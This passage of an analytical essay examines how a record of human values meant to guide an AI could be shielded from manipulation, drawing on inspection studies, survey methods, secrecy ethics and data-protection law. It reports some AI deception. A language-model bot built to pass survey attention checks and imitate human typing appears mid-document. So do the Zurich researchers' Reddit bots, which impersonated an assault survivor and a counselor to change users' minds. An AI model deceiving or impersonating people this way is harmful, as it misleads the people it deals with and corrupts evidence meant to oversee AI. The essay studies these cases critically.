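Each visit raises p, which discourages selling. It also raises g, because the seller sees where inspectors look and what excuses they accept. A seller who has had few visits might put p at 0.3 and have no idea how to hide fish, so g is 0 and the expected fine is 0.3F. A seller who has had many visits might put p at 0.5 but have learned to escape 60 percent of the time, which lowers the expected fine to 0.2F. In the researchers' simulations, frequent inspections eventually work better again.

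Some sellers learned to keep hake in a cooler behind the price board. Others learned to put it on ice and claim to have caught it in August, when that was legal, and officials were much less likely to fine them for it. By the end of the month, nearly 70 percent of the inspected stalls that still sold hake were using one of these tricks. An earlier version of the paper, *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak 2018), reported that hiding was about 3.5 times as common under frequent, predictable inspections as under any other schedule. That figure rests on few cases, because the shoppers found hidden fish in only 3 to 4 percent of visits to treated areas, or at most about 27 sightings.

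Someone trying to influence a value record could learn from repeated surveys in much the same way. Each round would reveal which firm does the interviews, how it finds people and which questions it repeats. Surveyors could change the questions every time, but then they couldn't compare one round with the next. Changing the polling firm or the method of contact would interfere less with comparisons, although it might shift the answers slightly.

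The experiment also tested an alternative that needed no surprise. In some areas, the fisheries service sent letters, flyers and posters asking shoppers to respect the ban. This alone cut sales of hake by 13 points, and sellers did not respond by hiding fish. The designers of a value record could publicise any organised attempt to influence it, although people who agreed with the organisers might respond by joining in.

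### Nursing homes and food courts

Inspections of American nursing homes are unannounced but regular, so staff slack off after one visit and improve before the next. Gandhi and colleagues found that 74 percent of inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one, and that the risk of inspection is close to zero for the first months after a visit. Effort rises with the risk of inspection, but by less and less as the risk grows. Making inspection equally likely at all times should therefore produce more total effort from the same number of inspections.

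Gandhi and colleagues calculate that the threat of inspection currently saves 886 lives a year. In their simulation, making the timing unpredictable would increase this by 10 percent, or about 89 lives, the same gain as from 10 percent more inspections. Regulators would have 2.7 percent less information about the homes in an average week. These figures come from the May 2026 revision of the paper. The estimated gain was 12 percent in the November 2025 version. No regulator has tried the change, so the estimate depends on homes responding to a steady risk of inspection as they now respond to a rising one.

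The simulation also suggests that additional inspections would save 50 percent more lives if their timing were unpredictable. This seems to conflict with the evidence from Chile, where frequent visits may have backfired. A likely reason is that nursing homes have faced roughly annual inspections under a 1987 law and presumably have little left to learn, whereas regular visits were new to the fish sellers. Anyone trying to distort a value record would also be new to it, so they would probably learn a lot from the early rounds.

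Even a few minutes' warning can change the result of an inspection. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, studied food businesses that share a building in Los Angeles County, such as those in hotels and food courts. Inspectors sometimes visit one of the businesses and sometimes several on the same day, when all but the first can see the inspector coming. Makofske compared each of 1,913 businesses with itself over 9,545 inspections between 2015 and 2018. When a business was the only one inspected that day, inspectors found 7.75 percent more violations and 16.3 percent more of the most serious kind. The true effect of surprise is probably larger, because the first business visited on a shared day is also surprised.

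A national survey gives far more warning than a surprise inspection of a food court. YouGov needed almost six weeks to interview the 51,993 people in Anthropic's survey. If the survey had been a surprise round, an organiser could have heard about it on the first day and campaigned for the other five weeks. Surveyors could finish a smaller online round in a day or two, but they would mostly reach people who answer quickly and miss many who work long hours or rarely go online.

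Surveyors could avoid this problem by interviewing people continuously instead of in rounds. Spread over two years, the same survey would need about 71 interviews a day. Each respondent would still be surprised, but the public would know that surveying never stops, and a leak would reveal nothing useful. This method is equivalent to the open average with very short intervals, and it deters campaigns for the same reason.

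### Danish hospitals

Surprise does not always reveal more. *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomized trial in 23 of Denmark's 30 public hospitals. All 23 received a date for a meeting with the inspectors and expected the inspection two days before that meeting. The inspectors came to 11 hospitals when expected and to the other 12 about three months early.

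They checked 113 standards and made 16,202 assessments. Hospitals fell short in 4.0 percent of assessments on surprise visits and 3.5 percent on announced ones. The estimated failure rate was 0.6 percentage points higher on surprise visits, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 points lower to 2.5 points higher. The researchers had planned for a difference of 5 points, which this interval rules out.

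The trial casts doubt on the idea that surprise always uncovers hidden faults, but its hospitals had little to gain from hiding any. The researchers had agreed not to publish individual results or let them affect a hospital's accreditation, so managers who knew the date had no formal reason to prepare, as Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge. Similarly, pollution did not fall on monitored days in American counties that were far below the legal limit. The Danish hospitals may also simply have been good, since both groups met about 96 percent of the standards. Australia still adopted short-notice assessments after its own trial in 2017 and now requires them at all its hospitals, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*.

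Surprise sampling is hard to test before relying on it. A pilot survey with no influence on any AI would give no one a reason to organise interference, so announced and unannounced rounds would probably produce similar results. The designers might conclude that they didn't need surprise, and discover their mistake only after the answers began to influence an AI.

### Performing an opinion

Surprise works on a kitchen because cleaning one takes time. A respondent can change an answer in a second, after the interview has begun.

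Nursing homes increase staff hours and admit fewer patients while inspectors are in the building, then immediately revert, according to a national study by Yiqun Chen and Marcus Dillender that the Center for Medicare Advocacy summarises. Inspectors stay for nearly five days on average, which is long enough for a home to call in extra nurses. Inspectors can also look at patients' records and injuries from earlier months, whereas a surveyor of people's values has no such evidence of what someone believed last month.

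An organiser could exploit this with a standing instruction. A movement might tell its members once that if anyone ever asks about AI, they should rate their own side's criteria 10 and everything else −10. Members who remember the instruction will follow it in any month, so its persistence is close to 1 and the timing of the survey makes no difference.

Surveyors can make a movement's standing instructions to its members harder to follow by limiting exaggeration. They could give each respondent 100 points to divide among the criteria. Members could still put all 100 points on the movement's favourite cause, but they would then have no influence over the other criteria.

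### Asking people at random moments

Psychologists already question people at surprise moments many times a day, using a method called experience sampling. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and his colleagues developed it in the 1970s with electronic pagers, and researchers now use phones. Participants agree to answer short questions whenever the device signals them. Researchers often divide the day into blocks and choose a random moment in each, which spaces out the signals while keeping them hard to predict.

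The method can reveal values that an ordinary poll misses. In a 2014 study, Wilhelm Hofmann and three colleagues signalled 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada five times a day for three days, asking whether they had done, received, seen or heard of anything moral or immoral in the past hour. Religious and non-religious people reported committing moral and immoral acts about equally often. A survey about the importance of morality might have found a larger difference, since people could answer according to how they like to see themselves.

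In a value record, such reports would show what people care about when nobody has just mentioned AI to them. An organiser would also find it tedious to coach supporters through dozens of small questions about their day. But because the reports concern ordinary life, they would reveal little about people's views on copying human minds or other questions that don't come up day to day, and a record is easiest to manipulate on those questions. The reports would also pick up passing moods, which the designers would have to average out.

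Repeated questions can change the people who answer them. In 2011, Alix Peterson Zwane and colleagues reported on five field experiments in which they randomly chose whom to survey and then measured behaviour without relying on what people said. In the three health experiments, being surveyed made people more likely to treat their drinking water or buy medical insurance. In the two experiments on small loans, it had no detectable effect on borrowing. The researchers suggest that a survey can draw people's attention to something they had been neglecting.

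Someone who answers questions about fairness on their phone five times a day may come to care more about fairness. The surveyors would then have distorted the record themselves. They can measure this effect by comparing long-standing participants with people answering for the first time, and limit it by replacing participants often. Frequent replacement also gives organisers less time to find out who is taking part.

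Gudrun Eisele and colleagues randomly assigned 163 students to receive three, six or nine questionnaires a day for two weeks, each with either 30 or 60 questions. Longer questionnaires made participants feel more burdened and lowered the quantity and quality of their answers, but more frequent ones did not. If that holds outside a student population, surveyors should ask a few questions often rather than many questions occasionally.

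### Censorship by the respondent

People who fear punishment give safe answers no matter when they are asked. Surveys that directly ask Chinese citizens whether they support the Communist Party regularly find that more than 90 percent do. In 2024, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick reported support of between 50 and 70 percent using a method that hides individual answers.

In a list experiment, surveyors show half the respondents a list of harmless statements, for example three, and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same list with a sensitive statement added. If the first group agrees with 1.4 statements on average and the second with 2.0, about 60 percent of people must agree with the sensitive one. Respondents don't reveal their individual views unless they agree with every statement on the list or none.

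Fear does not always make such a large difference. In list experiments in Russia in early 2015, Timothy Frye and colleagues found that support for Vladimir Putin was within about ten percentage points of what people said when asked directly. Surveyors would therefore have to measure self-censorship separately for each country and question.

List experiments also need far more respondents. With 2,170 interviews, a direct question that divides opinion evenly has a margin of error of about 2 points. If the counts in a list experiment have a standard deviation of 0.9, which is plausible, the margin with the same number of interviews is more than 7 points. Surveyors would need about 13 times as many interviews to get the same precision.

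Surprise may make self-censorship worse. A stranger who calls without warning to ask about religion or the government could be from the police, and the respondent has no time to find out. An invitation sent a week earlier would let people check who was asking.

Surprise sampling could also make people behave as if they were always being watched, which is what a regulator wants from a nursing home but a problem when recording values. If people know that surveyors may record their opinions at any moment, they may stop saying what they think even when nobody is asking. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped after the June 2013 revelations about American mass surveillance, and that the longer-term trend also turned downward. Other changes in public interest may explain part of this, but those readers had done nothing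 wrong, and many probably stayed away just because someone might be watching.

Self-censorship of this kind would damage the rest of the record too, because people would become as guarded in their letters, posts and conversations as in their survey answers. Surveyors can reduce the danger by sampling only people who have agreed to take part. Volunteers, however, are likely to be less afraid than people who refuse.

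### Answers written by machines

Surveying at unexpected times doesn't hinder a program that answers surveys, because it can respond at any hour. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built such a program from a language model and a prompt of about 500 words. It kept a consistent identity, including age, income and education, and imitated the way people move a mouse, type and correct their typing. It passed 99.8 percent of the attention checks that survey companies use to catch careless respondents and bots.

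Westwood also calculated that in seven national polls taken shortly before the 2024 American presidential election, between 10 and 52 false responses from such a program would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. Each response cost about five cents to produce. So few would have been enough because the polls were close, and a small number of false responses could also change the result of a close majority vote in a value record.

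At that price, the roughly 2,600 answers needed to move Anthropic's national result by up to five points would cost about $130. Most of the money would go on getting 2,600 false members onto YouGov's panel, which requires accounts that look genuine and have a history. They could then wait, because a false member costs almost nothing between surveys. Its answers never change, so in the earlier model it is a push with a persistence of 1.

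Surprise sampling can even increase the share of responses that come from programs. If surveyors close each round within hours to prevent leaks, programs will answer at once and fill places that slower human respondents would have taken. Surveyors could instead choose people first and wait for those particular people to reply, but that takes longer and makes the round easier to notice.

Some machine-written answers come from real participants. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero surveyed users of Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and about a third said they had used a language model to help with open-ended questions. They found that AI-written answers were more uniform than human ones and more positive, particularly about sensitive social groups. A value record built from such answers would partly reflect the values of the chatbots. An AI that took its aims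 from the record would be learning partly from an earlier AI, which a freeze is supposed to prevent.

Better attention checks are unlikely to solve the problem for long, because each new model can pass more of them. Checking that respondents exist is more promising. Surveyors can draw addresses at random from a postal list, write to the residents and interview them in person. A forger would then need control of real addresses and people there to be interviewed. But letters and visits cost more than online surveys, and they take weeks, which gives neighbours time to hear about them. People who have shown an interviewer where they live may also be more careful about what they say, which brings back the self-censorship that anonymity was meant to reduce.

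## Transparency: whether a public record can rest on a hidden date

Surprise sampling and hidden cutoff dates work only if people lack some information about a record that will affect them. The record's designers could hide the cutoff date, the rule that produces the date, or the existence of the record. Keeping the date secret for two years is much easier to defend than recording people's values without telling anyone that a record exists.

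### What each countermeasure hides

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) hides a date while publishing almost everything else about how it measures inflation. Its collectors gather most shop prices on one Tuesday near the middle of each month. The rule for choosing that Tuesday is public and covers bank holidays, but the ONS does not publish the dates in advance, in case retailers change their prices to influence the figures, a risk it calls hypothetical. It has since released the past dates, from January 2000 to November 2025, in response to a request.

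The collection day is only partly secret. The ONS announces well ahead when it will publish each month's figures, and it aims to publish them four or five weeks after that day. A retailer could therefore narrow the date to about two Tuesdays. That probably does little harm, because the local collection alone gathers around 150,000 prices a month and one shop can hardly move the result. People organising to influence a record of human values would have much more to gain, so its designers would have to guard the date more carefully.

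The five countermeasures hide different things:

| Countermeasure | Date | Rule that produces it | Existence of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret date | Known to a few people until the window closes | Public, though the date-setter's reasons may not be | Public |
| Randomized date, drawn in advance | Known to a few people until the window closes | Public | Public |
| Randomized date, drawn afterwards | Unknown to everyone until the draw | Public | Public |
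| Retroactive date | Public from the announcement | Unknown before the announcement | Often unknown before the announcement |
| Sealed archive | Can be public | Can be public | Public, unless the designers publish only a code |
| Surprise sampling | Unknown to respondents until interviews begin | Public | Public |

A date drawn after the window closes is not really a secret, since nobody is keeping it.

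It is harder to tell whether a retroactive date was kept secret, because the announcement might look the same either way. If the designers first think in 2028 of freezing the record, and choose a cutoff in 2019, they have hidden nothing. But if they decide in 2026 to close the record that year and announce this only in 2028, they have kept the date, the rule and possibly the record secret while people were still supplying evidence.

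### The case against secrecy

The philosophical case against a hidden date rests on four claims:

- A policy that would fail if officials announced it is probably unjust.
- People must be able to know the rules that apply to them.
- Rules should cover only what people do after the rules exist.
- People must be able to check that officials follow the rules.

Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. Announcing "we will close the record on March 14, 2028" would attract the campaigns the designers hoped to avoid, so a hidden date seems to fail this test. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out that police raids and currency devaluations would fail in the same way, and few people think it unjust to keep their dates secret. A more general maxim,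 "we will keep the date to ourselves until it has passed", can be made public without helping the campaigns' organisers.

Kant did not say how general a maxim should be, and a general enough maxim can excuse almost anything. The designers could also publish the maxim "We may hide whatever would spoil the record if people knew it" without defeating its purpose, and it would let them hide the whole record.

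The philosopher David Luban suggests narrowing the test, so that a plan's failure once announced counts against it only if the cause of the failure is at least partly morally justifiable. Forgers and bribers have no such justification, so the designers do them no wrong by hiding the date. A church that wants to time an honest revival has a better case, and the designers owe it a reason for hiding the date. Hiding the record itself would also keep the plan from people who might refuse to take part or demand a say in how it worked. They would have excellent grounds for doing so, so a hidden record fails Luban's version of the test, while a hidden date passes with some reservations.

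Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, would have allowed more secrecy. He thought that an action that would be wrong in the open could be right if done in secret, and that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret. On his view, designers might have a duty to hide the record if that let them collect more sincere evidence. Luban replies that leaders need some reason to believe they are wiser than the public before they act on such a view. His objection is stronger here because whoever sets the date may want the record to favor one side.

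The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued for public, forward-looking rules with a story about Rex, an inept king who fails to make law in eight ways. These include abusing retroactive legislation and not publicizing the rules people are expected to observe, according to *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008). Both objections are mainly about whether people can follow the rules. A driver cannot obey a speed limit that nobody has posted, but a respondent can answer sincerely without knowing whether the answer will count.

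A retroactive cutoff date punishes nobody, so it isn't unfair in the way retroactive punishment is, where people might have acted differently if they had known the rule. Ius et Iustitium's *The Moral Rule Against Retroactivity* describes a similar distinction in American law. In Calder v. Bull, Justice Samuel Chase distinguished ex post facto laws, which are mostly penal and which the Constitution forbids, from merely retroactive laws, which may be unwise but are allowed. Still, people can rely on a record without having to obey it. If the designers told a million people in 2027 that their answers would guide an AI, and then announced a 2026 cutoff, those people could fairly say that the designers had broken a promise.

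Two of Rex's other failures matter just as much for a measurement as for a criminal law. He changes the rules so often that nobody can plan around them, and he applies them differently from how he announced them. Designers who kept moving the cutoff date, or published one rule and used another, would deserve no trust even if the rule had never governed anyone's conduct.

The demand that people be able to check on officials is closest to John Rawls's idea of public rules. Rawls wanted everyone to know the principles of justice and to know that others know them. According to the encyclopedia, such principles must meet three conditions: they cannot depend on people being ignorant of them, people must be able to tell what the principles require of them, and others must be able to verify that people comply. A hidden date meets the first two, since it depends on ignorance of one fact rather than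 of the principle and requires nothing of respondents. But it fails the third, at least until the window closes.

G. A. Cohen objected that justice often has to rely on good faith. In wartime Britain, everyone was supposed to "do his bit", although nobody could say exactly how much that was. One reply is that verification matters more when people's burdens are large compared with the benefits. People may have to live for decades with an AI whose aims come from the record, so its designers' good faith is not enough.

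### Rules for the public and rules for officials

*Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (Dan-Cohen, 1984) draws a distinction within criminal law that resembles the one between a measurement and a rule of conduct. It imagines the public and officials in separate soundproof rooms. The public hears only conduct rules, such as "do not steal". Officials hear only decision rules, such as "do not punish someone who stole under duress". If the public knew about the duress defence, some people might give in to threats too easily. Without the defence, judges would have to punish people for yielding to pressure that the judges themselves might not have resisted. Because the public can't hear the decision rules, the law can deter crime and still show compassion to people who acted under duress.

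In practice, officials and citizens learn each other's rules, so a rule meant to guide officials' decisions can also affect how citizens behave. A cutoff date fits this description well because it determines which evidence the compilers use, while the public needs only rules against forgery, bribery and the like. Campaigns timed to the date are a side effect of the public knowing it, and hiding the date keeps the public from knowing it until the window closes.

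This is a good reason to treat a hidden date differently from a secret law. But the defendants in Dan-Cohen's example are unlikely to complain, because they expect punishment and receive mercy, while people who learn that a value record closed in the week after a terrorist attack may have a serious complaint. Dan-Cohen also stresses that he is not endorsing the practice, and concludes that it can be compatible with the rule of law and still leave moral dilemmas.

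This separation cannot last forever. Once an AI acts on the aims it took from the record, those aims may work much like conduct rules, for example if the AI refuses certain requests or helps to enforce the law. The designers should therefore disclose the date and the evidence before the AI uses them.

### A date in the next two years, disclosed afterwards

The political theorist Dennis Thompson argues in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that a secret can be acceptable in a democracy if the decision to keep it was public and officials justified that decision publicly. Suppose a parliament passes a law that reads, "The record closes on a date in the next two years, disclosed afterwards." Citizens would know that there was a secret, roughly what it concerned and when it would end.

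That sentence alone would not be enough, because it leaves the date-setter almost unlimited freedom. To satisfy Thompson's condition, the law should also settle:

- who or what chooses the date, and by what rule
- where the date-setter must publish a commitment before the window opens
- the latest day for disclosing the date
- what happens if the date-setter cannot or will not disclose it.

Legislators would also have to explain why openly averaging surveys over the two years would not give the same protection. If they had no good answer, the secrecy would be unjustified, however carefully they had arranged it.

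Throughout the window, officials would have to refuse to say whether the record had closed. If they truthfully said "not yet" until it closed and then declined to comment, their silence would reveal the date. American agencies already give similar answers, called Glomar responses, which neither confirm nor deny that a document exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers these responses compatible with Kant's test if the public has debated the permitted reasons and independent checks prevent abuse.

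In *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, Rahul Sagar raises a problem for this approach, which is that citizens cannot use elections to control officials if they lack the information needed to judge them. A law that forces disclosure after two years partly addresses this problem, since some state secrets stay classified for much longer. But if the freeze is final, voters who discover an abuse then can only punish the people responsible, not undo the abuse. A gap between disclosure and use would help if a court or auditor could reject the record for a proven breach of the rules, but not merely for an unwelcome result.

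Some governments instead defend secrecy as a necessity, an argument that would let the designers skip the public debate. The Blog of the APA (2026) examines a version in which citizens' right to accountability holds until the danger passes some threshold. Someone has to decide when the danger has passed it, and people who believe superintelligence is near could claim that it already has. Thompson's condition is safer because they would have to argue their case before being allowed to keep the secret.

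His condition also assumes a public that can authorise the secret and later repeal the law. No parliament represents all of humanity, and a company that builds a value record may answer only to its owners. The company could publish the rule and invite comments, as a legislature might, but people in other countries could not vote against it, and permission from one government would not settle the matter for them.

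Retroactive dates fit Thompson's approach well. A parliament can openly debate whether to close the record in 2015 or 2019, because no campaign begun during the debate can affect either year. It must exclude every date after the debate began, or organisers will start campaigning before the members decide. Hindsight is still a problem, since every party can look up which year suits it best, but that is better than a single date-setter looking it up in private.

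### Whether gaming justifies secrecy

Companies and governments often say that they must keep decision-making algorithms secret because people would game them. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue that such claims are often exaggerated. They consider gaming a serious danger only if the evidence an algorithm uses is loosely tied to what it is supposed to measure, people can easily alter that evidence, and the alterations lead to mistaken decisions.

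In a value record, some kinds of evidence reflect a person's values more closely and are harder to fake than others. Lifelong religious practice is closely tied to what a person values and hard to fake. Exaggerated survey ratings and planted web pages are easy to produce, and a hidden date deters neither. It works mainly against short campaigns, so designers who defend it as protection against gaming in general claim too much.

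They may also have other motives. Strandburg told NYU Law's *Inner Workings* that she and Cofone felt the gaming argument was sometimes an excuse to avoid debating trade secrecy or how far an algorithm could be explained. In a later article, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that opacity can hide bias, inefficiency or shirking by decision-makers. They propose examining the pattern of errors and how outcomes differ across groups. The designers of a value record could let outsiders do something similar after disclosure, by comparing the chosen month with the months around it. If the differences on many unrelated questions all favoured the date-setter's side, that would justify an investigation, though it wouldn't prove cheating.

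Openness can even improve a measurement. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) presents a model in which a firm benefits, under a broad set of conditions, from showing users how its algorithm works. A published cutoff date might help in a similar way, because people who knew when the record would close could read about unfamiliar questions, discuss them and reach more considered views. With a hidden date, the record would include many people's views from before they had thought about the subject.

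Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, offer more support for some opacity. They describe gaming as a series of moves and countermoves, in which people change their behaviour to get better treatment and decision-makers adjust the algorithm in response. They find that laws encouraging or discouraging these moves have mixed effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and autonomy, so more disclosure is not automatically better. Their argument is stronger for a value record than for a credit score. A lender that discovers gaming can change its formula the next month, but the designers of a frozen record can't respond after the freeze, so a public date lets manipulators make the last move.

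A cutoff date can be kept secret without leaving anyone free to change it. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll and colleagues (2017) aim to show that a decision-maker followed a rule fixed in advance and applied it consistently, which they call procedural regularity. They argue that overseers often need only partial transparency for this. Their method creates audit logs by combining cryptographic commitments with zero-knowledge proofs. According to *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, these logs can assure the public that all decisions came from the same policy.

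If the designers of a sealed archive publish the size of jump that counts as suspicious, organisers will know what to stay under. The designers could avoid this by committing to a hidden limit of, say, six points, applying it after the window closes and then revealing it. They would need zero-knowledge proofs only if they wanted to keep the limit secret for a later record.

Proving that a cutoff rule was set in advance doesn't prove that it is fair. A date-setter who wanted the record to look more religious could commit two years ahead to the week after a major religious festival, and the commitment would pass every check. Choosing the date by lottery would prevent this.

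In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park propose using cryptography to hold governments accountable for secret laws, including some whose existence is classified. Such tools might help a court supervise a hidden value record, but they could not provide the public justification that Thompson requires, because the public would not know the record existed.

### What the losing side can check

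A losing side that can't check the date has a good reason to doubt the record. Suppose the designers have surveys from 24 months, and the record turns out to use the month that was worst for one movement. Before the result, a member of that movement thought there was a 10 percent chance that the date-setter would cheat by picking that month. An honest date-setter, equally likely to pick any month, had a 1 in 24 chance of hitting it. The member should now put the chance of cheating at

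0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/24),

or about 73 percent. The date-setter may be innocent, but the suspicion is still reasonable. A valid commitment would show that nobody picked the month after seeing the surveys, and a lottery using a public source of randomness would leave nothing to pick.

The encyclopedia's account of Rawls includes the claim that people are more likely to support institutions they see as just. Experiments suggest that openness helps, though less than one might hope. In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?*, Jenny de Fine Licht, Daniel Naurin and colleagues (2014) gave people descriptions of decisions about schools. Transparency could make people more willing to accept how a decision had been made, but a careful justification after a closed meeting generally did as well as an open meeting. The open meeting did better only when its discussion came close to a democratic ideal.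 These results are encouraging for a date disclosed afterwards with reasons. But the school decisions were hypothetical and low-stakes, and nobody was told that the outcome would bind them permanently.

Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2019), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, found that people's acceptance of a decision depended far more on whether they liked the outcome than on how officials had reached it. Many people who disliked a value record would therefore reject it even if its date had been public all along. Being able to check the procedure might still matter a great deal to people with no strong view of the outcome, because they would have to decide whether other people's complaints were justified.

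The American draft lottery of December 1969 shows how outsiders can catch a bad draw. On live television, officials drew capsules containing the 366 possible birth dates from a glass container to set the order in which young men would be drafted. They had not mixed the capsules properly, and dates late in the year tended to come out early. The government eventually called men with numbers up to 195, which included 26 of the 31 December birthdays. A fair draw would have included about 17 on average. Statisticians spotted the pattern in the published results, and officials changed the method for the next lottery.

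Nobody could find a flaw in a cutoff-date lottery by looking for a pattern in its results, because it produces only one date. To check the draw, the losing side would need to inspect the procedure beforehand and repeat the calculation afterwards.

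## Consent: being recorded without notice and bound by the result

People who accept that the draw was fair may still object that nobody asked them to take part. They might agree to let surveyors observe them but not agree to a new use of things they said years ago. They might agree to both and still refuse to live under an AI whose aims come from the result.

Each countermeasure raises a different problem for these forms of consent. Surprise sampling can record people before they know about it. A retroactive date allows old posts, letters and survey answers to be used as evidence for a purpose their writers had never heard of. With secret and randomized dates, people are asked to accept a binding result without knowing when their views will count, and a sealed archive makes it harder for them to withdraw anything.

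### Observation without notice

Surprise sampling can be done openly. When a pollster calls without warning, the person who answers learns at once that it is a survey and can hang up. Covert sampling, in which surveyors record what people say or do without telling them, needs a much stronger justification.

In the United States, the Common Rule governs research on people that federal agencies conduct or support. Researchers normally need each participant's informed consent, but an institutional review board, a committee that checks the ethics of a study, can waive it or let researchers leave out some of the usual information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR Subtitle A* (2019) sets five conditions, and covert sampling for a value record would struggle with most of them:

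1. The research must involve no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people meet in daily life or a routine examination. Noting remarks on a public forum in Canada would probably qualify. Recording what people say about the government in a country that jails its critics would not.
2. The researchers could not practicably do the work without the waiver. This is hard to claim, because people in experience-sampling studies agree to take part and still can't predict when the questions will come. The designers could reply that those who refuse hold different views, but that argument would excuse almost any survey from asking.
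3. If the research uses information that identifies people, it could not practicably use anything less. Compilers need to know that each answer comes from a different real person, but they could check this and then remove the names.
4. The waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare. Anyone who would have refused loses the chance to stay out of the record.
5. Where appropriate, researchers must give participants more information afterwards, which is known as debriefing. The designers could do this only if they kept a way to contact people, which is harder once they have removed the names.

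A board also can't waive consent for storing or reusing a person's identifiable information if that person has already refused to give broad consent for it.

A board could apply all these rules and still ignore the largest risk, which is that an AI takes bad aims from the record. That would be a long-range effect of applying what a study finds. Boards should not consider such possible effects, including those on public policy, according to the US health department's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). Many value records would never reach a board anyway, because the Common Rule does not generally cover privately funded company projects and exempts most anonymous surveys.

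European law covers companies too. Article 14(5)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets researchers skip individual notice if giving it would make their goal impossible or seriously impair it. But *What are the exemptions for research*, a guide from the British regulator, the ICO, explains that this exception applies only to data they did not obtain directly from the person. For data obtained directly, Article 13 requires notice when the data is collected.

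In December 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Stockholm transport company whose ticket inspectors wore body cameras. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-422/24* (2025) requires that passengers receive certain information immediately, though a warning sign can carry the most important parts. An adviser to the court had argued that observing people counts as direct collection even if they do not knowingly provide anything, according to PPC Land's *Body cameras require immediate disclosure under GDPR, EU court rules*. Designers who secretly observed people themselves therefore could not use the exception.

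Researchers might be able to withhold notice when they obtain recordings or posts from another organisation. The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) accepts "covert research" where notice would bias the data, but only when strictly necessary. Researchers need safeguards such as ethical review, and they should publish information about the project or tell people individually once this can no longer spoil it. The draft's example is a study of reports of suspected child abuse, in which the accused would object if they knew. The risk that somebody might exaggerate an opinion is a much weaker reason for withholding notice.

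Article 13 requires notice when collection begins, so an unannounced survey can comply. In another EDPB example, researchers phone a random sample of people and explain the main points just before the interview. Surveyors for a value record could do the same, which would give organisers little time to coach anyone. They would still have to say that the answers may guide an AI, because the notice must state the purpose.

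A government could also announce that surveyors may contact anyone during the next two years. Some American university hospitals similarly tell all incoming patients that researchers may review their records, and others let patients refuse, according to recommendations available from the Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026).

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In April 2025, users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, learned that University of Zurich researchers had secretly run AI accounts there to test whether AI could change people's minds. The bots posted more than a thousand comments and posed as, among others, a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counselor, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. VICE's *AI Chatbots Secretly Ran a Mind Control Experiment on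 Reddit* reported that a separate bot scanned users' profiles to tailor the comments to them.

According to Ho's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), the researchers disclosed the experiment to the forum's moderators, who told its 3.8 million users. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* reported that the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The university at first stood by its approval of the study, though the principal investigator received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reported that the university then promised to review its procedures and said the researchers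 had decided not to publish. Reddit threatened legal action.

Surprise sampling would probably cause less anger than the Reddit bots did, because surveyors don't impersonate anyone or try to change minds. But people recorded covertly would learn that their remarks might help to govern them, whereas the Reddit users learned only that they had argued with machines.

The debriefing told users what had happened but gave them no choice about it, and the ethics approval did not save the results. The designers of a value record could face a similar demand to discard everything they had collected covertly. By then the contents might be public, so people who disliked the result would have a strong motive to make that demand, and the lack of consent would give them a legitimate ground for reopening the record.

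The secrecy was also hard to defend as necessary. The moderators said they had helped more than a dozen research teams before, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a copy of the 404 Media article. They also said OpenAI had studied persuasion using the forum's data without experimenting on its users.

### New uses of old data

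A retroactive cutoff date relies on things people wrote for other reasons. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, addressed a similar practice in a February 2024 post listed on its *Technology Blog* (2024). The FTC wrote that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using customers' data to train AI and tells them only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms, as quoted in Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024).

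The FTC had applied this principle two decades earlier, when it charged Gateway Learning, the company behind the reading course Hooked on Phonics, with changing its privacy policy so that it could share customers' data without telling them or getting their consent. In 2023 it brought a similar case against the genetic-testing company 1Health.io. The 2024 post was only a warning, but its description would closely fit a platform that promised its users one thing and then quietly gave their posts to the compilers of a value record.

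Open notice can make reuse lawful even without individual consent. In May 2025, a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult European users. Meta had first announced the plan and let people object. The ruling came in urgent proceedings, so it did not finally settle the question.

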